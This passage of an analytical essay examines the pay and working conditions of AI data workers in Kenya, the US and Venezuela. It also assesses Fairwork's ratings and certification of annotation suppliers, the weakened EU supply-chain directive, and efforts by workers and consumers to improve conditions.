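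A randomised trial of Sama's own programme is far better evidence. *Evaluating Sama's Training and Job Programs in Nairobi, Kenya* (Atkin, Schoar and Wahnschafft, 2021) followed 1,115 applicants who were randomly assigned to get a ten-day course in digital skills, the course and a referral for a job at Sama, or neither. About two and a half years later, the people with a referral earned 37% more than those with neither, and their unemployment rate was 10 percentage points lower. The earnings gain was 60% for women and 26% for men.

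Those averages cover everyone who got a referral, but only about half of them ever worked at Sama, so the gain for those who did was roughly twice as large. The course alone slightly reduced earnings at first and had no measurable effect by the end, so the gain came from the job. Atkin and colleagues partnered with Sama, but random assignment makes it hard for a company to select the people most likely to succeed.

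This is strong evidence against the view that the workers would be better off without the work, though neither Graham nor his co-authors claim that. Muldoon and colleagues cite the trial and accept that some workers paid off debts, studied or supported their parents on a Sama wage. The trial doesn't clear the company either, since a job can be much better than the alternative and still involve unpaid work on Saturdays. People with a referral also worked 22% more hours, so their hourly earnings rose by only about 12%. Most of the benefit came from having regular work in a city short of it, which is Robinson's point again.

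Anwar (2019), in *Does economic upgrading lead to social upgrading in contact centers*, summarised research with Graham on South African call centres. When firms there moved into more valuable services, conditions improved for some agents and got worse for others. More outsourcing therefore doesn't necessarily raise or lower standards.

### Where data workers live

Nobody has a census of data workers. GIZ says they are disproportionately in the Global South, and cites youth unemployment and weak regulation as reasons. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa*, which also surveyed 81 moderators, identified 17 major firms that served mainly North American and European clients. An undergraduate, Cunyan Ma, has mapped 13 labelling companies, 141 of their customers and worker sites in 31 countries. Ma told Brown University, in *Brown student maps the hidden global labor powering AI* (2026),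 that the map is not comprehensive. It also uses company offices to represent workers' locations, so it will miss many people who work from home.

Many data workers live in rich countries. The Communications Workers of America and the campaign group TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers and interviewed 15 for the union's report *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. The median wage was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. A quarter relied on public assistance, and only 23% had health insurance from their employer. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, mostly unpaid. Three unpaid hours a week would cut the typical worker's real rate to about $13.60 an hour.

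The union concludes that AI is driving a race to the bottom in rich and poor countries alike. But its survey may have attracted people with grievances, and the median pay it found, $15 an hour, is far above what data workers earn in some poorer countries. In RESET's *“Magic” AI Is Exploiting Data Labour in the Global South*, the researcher Milagros Miceli puts their pay at up to $2 an hour in Kenya and $1.70 in Argentina, against a starting rate of $18 in the United States. Given the union's median, many American workers probably earn less than $18, but even $15 is more than seven times the Kenyan rate before adjusting for prices.

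That gap is also a problem for Graham's economic argument. If all data work could move as easily as his example implies, no client would pay an American $15 for work a Kenyan does for $2. Some of the work must depend on American English, local knowledge or a client's wish to keep it in the United States. The idea of a planetary labour market probably fits simple image labelling well, but other data work less well.

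Venezuela is closer to Graham's description. *Data Work and Platform Extractivism* (Posada, 2026) draws on interviews with 38 data workers, most of them Venezuelan, along with web traffic and the instructions given to annotators. One family began labelling images during the pandemic, after their 13-year-old son opened an account and earned 18 cents. The children labelled road scenes on a type of computer the government had once given to schoolchildren, and the parents labelled shop and warehouse goods. The family's best day was in December 2020, when they made $20. Then the best-paid task disappeared and rates fell. By the summer of 2021 they could not reach one platform's minimum payout of $5 a week.

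One family's experience can't establish a trend in wages, but it is consistent with what a race to the bottom would look like for a household. In a podcast interview with Hendrix (2026), *Julián Posada on the People Powering AI and the Platforms Exploiting Them*, Posada recalled that Graham's earlier research had found online work concentrated in countries with strong outsourcing industries, such as India and the Philippines. A colleague then noticed heavy traffic to data work platforms from Venezuela, which nobody could explain. Economic collapse turned out to be a large part of the reason, because people with computers and some education suddenly needed dollars.

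### What the colonial comparison adds

Cheap, movable labour explains most of this without the railway comparison. It accounts for the Venezuelan boom and for the pressure on Kenyan regulators. The colonial comparison would not lead anyone to expect American data workers to be on food assistance. It also blurs the difference between coercion and need. Kenyans had no say in colonial rule, whereas people apply to work at Sama, though those with few alternatives do so from a weak position. Sama's managers reported about 40,000 applicants waiting at any one time.

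Colonial history, as well as wage levels, helps to explain which low-wage countries get the work. Nairobi attracts clients partly because it has many educated English speakers, and English is widespread there because Britain ruled Kenya. India has the same advantage from British rule, and the Philippines from American rule.

Posada claims more broadly that data work belongs to a long history of labour exploitation, resource appropriation and colonial power. The best reason to take this claim seriously is that Graham's economic argument starts from cheap Kenyan labour without explaining why it is cheap. Colonial history is surely part of the explanation, but it applies just as much to cut flowers or garments, so it is not specific to AI.

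The comparison with colonialism could be more useful if applied to ownership. Muldoon and colleagues cite Michael Kwet, who defines digital colonialism as control over software, hardware and network connections. On that view, the main harm is that Kenya supplies labour to systems it will never own, and higher wages alone would not fix it. India, also a former British colony, is an awkward case for this theory because its outsourcing boom persuaded international institutions that such work could be a route out of poverty.

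## What Graham asks companies, lawmakers, workers and users to do

In the Los Angeles Times, Muldoon, Graham and Cant made four proposals for "rewiring the machine". Workers should build unions and associations that cross borders and bring office and manual staff together. Campaigners should press consumer brands to guarantee minimum pay and conditions at every supplier. Governments should set minimum working standards, ideally through a global agreement such as an International Labour Organization convention, because companies can move work out of a country that acts alone. Workers should also share control of companies, through cooperatives or boards on which they hold half the seats.

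Graham and his co-authors wrote that even if all four proposals succeeded, global capitalism "might still stand in the way", since investors have previously threatened to withdraw their money when faced with such rules. They offered no answer to this except that people should defend workers' rights anyway.

Graham's own work concentrates on pressure on companies, and Fairwork is his means of applying it.

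### How a Fairwork score works

Fairwork judges AI suppliers on five principles: fair pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation. Each is worth two points, and a company can earn the second only if it has the first. For pay, the first point requires the local minimum wage for all hours worked, and the second requires a living wage. For representation, the first point requires a company to state in writing that it will bargain with an independent body of workers. It earns the second by formally recognising such a body and moving towards a collective agreement, or by giving workers a real part in running the company.

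Researchers read public documents, ask managers for evidence and interview workers. External reviewers score the anonymised evidence separately, then everyone meets to agree on a provisional score. Fairwork gives a point only when there is proof that the company met the standard. A missing point can therefore mean that the company broke the standard, or just that nobody could confirm it complied.

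Before publishing a score, Fairwork shows the company a provisional one and a list of changes that would raise it, which can prompt the company to improve. In 2025, for example, workers at Sama told Fairwork that compulsory meetings and corrections could fall outside their paid hours. Sama rewrote its overtime policy to count them as working time, and Fairwork gave it the first point for pay. Graham told the University of Oxford that many companies had improved conditions to get a higher score.

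### The published AI ratings

Graham's unnamed pilot firm is almost certainly Sama. It was the first AI supplier that Fairwork scored, and its first score matches the zero that Graham mentioned in the Observer's joint interview. Cant, Ustek Spilda and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Fairwork AI Ratings 2023* that their interviews at Sama left them "deeply shocked and saddened".

The highest published AI score belongs to Humans in the Loop, a Bulgarian company that gives annotation work to refugees and people in conflict zones. *Fairwork AI Ratings 2024/5* (Alyanak, Brittain and colleagues, 2025) gave it 6 out of 10 after it made 14 changes. The company had promised at least €4 an hour, but its first audit of what workers received found that fees and other deductions could take up to 40% in some places, leaving as little as €2.40. It raised the minimum to €5 and told its local partners to deduct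 no more than 10%, which would leave at least €4.50 if they comply. Humans in the Loop already intended to raise pay, so the increase was not entirely due to Fairwork.

Fairwork (2025) gave Appen's centre in the Philippines 4 out of 10 after 15 changes, with no points for conditions. Appen introduced a wellness programme for content moderators, with ten extra days of paid leave and access to counselling. Moderators can also blur disturbing images, but managers admitted that moderators have to remove the blur whenever it hides what they need to judge.

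Fairwork's *AI Supply Chain Evaluation* (2026) covers Tinkogroup, an Estonian company whose contractors mostly live in Ukraine. It lists 15 changes but gives no score, which is a step backwards for a method that relies on public comparison. One change lets long-serving contractors request a review of their employment status but gives them no route to a permanent job.

| Company and year of report | Score out of 10 | Changes, including promises | Evidence from workers |
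|---|---|---|---|
| Sama, 2023 | 0 at first, then 5 | 24 | Interviews |
| Humans in the Loop, 2025 | 6 | 14 | 19 survey replies, 6 interviews |
| Appen, Philippines, 2025 | 4 | 15 | 129 survey replies, 14 interviews |
| Sama, 2025 | 3 | 22 | 32 interviews |
| Tinkogroup, 2026 | Not published | 15 | 23 survey replies, 8 interviews |

Sama's second result is the best test of whether the changes last. Fairwork (2025) could not confirm that Sama had carried out seven of its 24 earlier commitments. One-year contracts, which Sama had reportedly made standard in 2023, were still not the default. Workers still described unpaid waits between contracts and said they feared losing their jobs if they complained. However, Sama's contracts now matched the length of clients' projects more closely.

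The fall in Sama's score from 5 to 3 probably exaggerates any decline. Fairwork gave some points for promises in 2023 but counted only existing policies and practices in 2025, so conditions at Sama may have improved even though its score fell. Sama and Fairwork also disagree about the living wage. Sama leaves workers' dependants out of its food costs, and Fairwork objects that food is usually a poor household's largest expense.

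### From suppliers to lead firms

By 2024 Graham planned to go beyond suppliers to the lead firms, the brands whose orders set the terms for the rest of the network. In 2025 he told NU-Q Views that Fairwork had created a certificate for consumer-facing companies, which must give access to their suppliers in return.

This is a sensible response to the race to the bottom, because a lead firm gains less by moving work from Kenya to India if it writes the same standards into every supplier's contract.

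According to Fairwork's *Certification for the human labour behind AI*, the certifier is now a non-profit company spun out of the university, with Graham as executive director. It awards two badges. "Onboard", which lasts 12 months, means that Fairwork has checked a project, including workers' testimony, and that the lead firm has accepted a binding plan to fix any problems. "Endorsed" means Fairwork has verified the fixes. Either badge normally covers one project, so a company could seek certification for only its best-run contract.

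In November 2026 the website named no certified lead firm, and its two AI case studies were of suppliers, Sama and Humans in the Loop. Lack of time doesn't fully explain the absence of lead firms. Fairwork had launched the scheme by July 2025, and its estimates for the stages before a decision add up to 23 to 40 weeks, so a company that applied that summer could have had a badge by the spring of 2026. Some companies may be going through the process privately, since Fairwork keeps audit reports confidential unless the company publishes them.

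According to the website, conditions also improved for more than 16 million workers, though its figures are labelled "illustrative". The AI operations in the table together had roughly 4,900 workers, so nearly all of the 16 million must work elsewhere, presumably for ride-hailing, delivery and freelance platforms. The total probably includes everyone covered by a changed policy, whether or not they noticed a difference.

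### Can companies be trusted to volunteer?

Companies that let researchers in are unlikely to be typical. Fairwork responds that it can score an unwilling company using public documents and workers' accounts. It partly did this in 2025, when Sama took part but refused to give access to its sites or allow a company-wide survey, so the researchers found workers through unions, other contacts and social media.

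Fairwork gives up this power when it certifies companies. It can't certify a lead firm that denies access to suppliers or obstructs contact with workers, so a company with something to hide can choose not to apply. In 2024 Graham promised to hold lead firms accountable when they failed to improve. To do that, Fairwork would have to publish scores for companies that never asked to be scored.

Negotiation creates a different problem, since a company can change a document more easily than a manager's behaviour. Workplace Insight's *Online gig economy is failing to meet even the most basic labour standards* reports that six of the 16 online work platforms in Fairwork's 2025 ratings formally recognised the right to organise, up from two, but none could show that it was bargaining with workers or sharing control with them. Fairwork tries to address this problem with worker interviews and follow-up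 audits. It lowered Sama's score after finding that the company had not kept its promises, but this was two years after Fairwork had given it points for them.

Certification also creates a possible conflict of interest, because lead firms pay Fairwork for it, at individually quoted prices. Fairwork replies that it is a non-profit with no commercial stake in the outcome, but it still needs income, and a certifier that fails too many firms may lose customers. The academic ratings were less exposed to this pressure, since Germany's development ministry funded the 2025 Sama report and Fairwork took no money from Sama. The separation was less complete for the 2023 report, because Sama's lead collaborator on it was also an expert at the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, which supported the project. The initial score of zero suggests that this did not make the researchers lenient.

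Fairwork also needs to settle what its lower badge means. According to Fairwork's Oxford site, a lead firm receives the Onboard badge after the first stage, before the audit of its supply chain. But according to the certifier's own site, the badge first requires evidence from suppliers and workers. The certifier's rule is much better, because without it a company could advertise the badge before anyone had spoken to an annotator.

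### The EU's supply-chain law

Graham argued in 2024 that companies' ability to move data work between countries weakens regulators in Kenya but strengthens those in Europe, because companies can't move their European customers. He therefore expected AI companies to accept the EU's supply-chain directive rather than give up the European market.

He called the directive "proposed", but according to Clifford Chance (2026) it had passed on 24 May 2024, two months before he spoke. Its central duty, according to Hellewell's *Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive* (2026), is that large companies must identify, prevent and reduce harm to human rights and the environment in their own operations, their subsidiaries and their value chains.

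In February 2025, before any company had to comply, the European Commission proposed to cut the law back. The amendments came into force on 18 March 2026:

- Accountancy Europe (2026) reports that the threshold for EU companies rose from 1,000 employees to 5,000. They must also have a turnover above €1.5 billion, according to National Law Review's *Corporate Reporting and Due Diligence Entering a New Era in the EU* (2026).
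- The maximum fine is now 3% of worldwide turnover. Under the old law, each country's maximum had to be at least 5%, as JD Supra's *EU Sustainability Omnibus Published in the Official Journal* explains.
- Member states no longer have to let victims sue under a common EU standard, so claims will depend mainly on national law.
- Countries have until 26 July 2028 to write the directive into national law, and companies must comply from 26 July 2029.

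The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre estimates that the reduction in scope excludes 70% of the companies previously covered, leaving 2,907 companies in 1,447 corporate groups, a third of them with headquarters outside the EU. The law applies to foreign companies based on their turnover within the EU, so the largest American technology companies are very likely still covered. A European AI start-up with a few hundred employees is not covered, even if its suppliers use many annotators.

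Graham was therefore right about Europe's reach over the biggest lead firms, but the help he expected will come at least five years after his interview. A Kenyan moderator also may not be able to sue in a European court. In *The King is Dead, Long Live the King*, Rühl (2026) urges member states to let victims claim damages anyway.

He had also left out a third option, which was for companies to lobby to weaken the directive rather than obey it or leave Europe. Many corporate and trade groups campaigned against the common right to sue. The pressure has continued, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Joint Trade Association Letter to Senate Leadership re EU CSDDD* (2026), published in November, calls the directive a threat to the American economy and to American sovereignty. According to García Esteban (2026), in *EU Trade Deals Must Uphold The Due Diligence Rules Europe Passed*, the EU has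 promised Washington that the directive will not unduly restrict transatlantic trade. The three authors were right to worry about global capitalism, although the threat came more through lobbying and trade talks than through investors taking their money elsewhere.

García Esteban adds that the EU's trade agreements with Kenya and India include no trade sanctions for serious breaches of labour commitments. Kenya and India are two of the three countries in Graham's example of how data work moves.

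The delay may also reduce demand for certification. Fairwork sells its badges partly as preparation for the directive, and says on its website that such laws "now extend accountability across supply chains". A company with no duties under the directive before 2029 has less reason to pay for an audit in 2026.

### What data workers have won

Graham thinks the root of the problem is the imbalance of power between data workers and the institutions that govern their jobs. He told the University of Oxford that little will change unless workers build collective power. He thinks this is very hard in a planetary labour market, and that workers will increasingly have to organise across countries.

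Fairwork's 2025 interviews at Sama point to more local obstacles. A 26-year-old image annotator, whom the researchers call Faith, worked on six-month contracts with no guarantee of renewal. When staff raised problems, she said, managers reminded them that many people wanted the job. A company can replace someone like Faith without moving any work abroad. Permanent contracts would make it safer for her to join a union, even if the global market did not change.

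Kenyan data workers have nevertheless organised. Their groups include the Data Labelers Association and Techworker Community Africa, and some moderators belong to an international union alliance. Many of their members are suing Meta and outsourcing firms such as Sama over the harm content moderation did to them. In September 2025, 35 workers went to court to challenge a Kenyan bill that could limit outsourcing firms' liability for labour and human rights abuses. Kenya's president has promised a million jobs in digital services, so the bill looks like an example of the race to the bottom Graham describes.

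The groups also helped Fairwork recruit interviewees after Sama refused access to its sites. This modest achievement meant the company could no longer decide whether researchers heard from its staff.

They have made less progress on collective bargaining. Sama adopted a policy that accepts workers' right to join a union and bargain collectively, but by October 2025 it had not recognised any independent workers' body. Among the companies with published AI scores, only Appen earned a point for representation, and none earned the second point, which is available for a recognised union or a cooperative. The proposal in the Los Angeles Times for worker-run companies and shared boards is even further from being adopted.

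### Complicit consumers and student buyers

In 2024 Graham said that consumers "will have to recognise that they are complicit" in the conditions of the workers behind the products they use. A year later he told NU-Q Views that individuals have very little power to change those conditions. Both can be true, because a person can share responsibility for something they can't fix alone. But blame normally depends on knowing about a harm and being able to avoid it. According to Graham, most users know almost nothing about this labour, and Fairwork hasn't named a certified lead firm whose products they could choose instead.

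In 2025, Graham advised acting in groups. He said students could work through classes, associations and unions, and "put conditions on purchasing by demanding improvement". He did not explain how universities should buy AI or name any that had set such conditions.

Still, a university has much more bargaining power than a student, who has to accept the company's terms to subscribe to a chatbot. A university that buys 20,000 licences negotiates a contract, and could ask for a list of data work suppliers or an independent audit before it signs. Graham accepted that companies might ignore one group, but was sure they would listen if enough groups around the world pressed them.

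### The anti-sweatshop comparison

Graham models these requests on the campaigns that held clothing brands responsible for their suppliers' factories. He said the campaigns did not end sweatshops, but helped make it normal to expect lead firms to impose decent conditions on suppliers.

The comparison with clothing works well in one respect, because in both industries a few famous companies that care about their reputations buy from many obscure ones. SOMO's research on the suppliers of five technology companies suggests that campaigners would have only a few companies to target.

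The history also shows the limits of relying on reputation to protect workers. In 2013, long after campaigners had turned their attention to the brands, the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh, which housed garment factories, collapsed and killed more than 1,130 people. Human Rights Watch's *Robust Guidelines for EU Companies Vital to Accountability Law* (2026), about a submission to the European Commission on the supply-chain directive, recalls the death toll.

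Data work is harder to police than clothing production in some ways. A shirt has a label and passes through customs, whereas non-disclosure agreements can hide which company ordered a batch of annotated images. Governments also can't penalise data work by suspending tariff benefits, because nobody pays tariffs on annotated images. García Esteban describes how the trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada allows that penalty against a single factory if it denies workers the freedom to organise.
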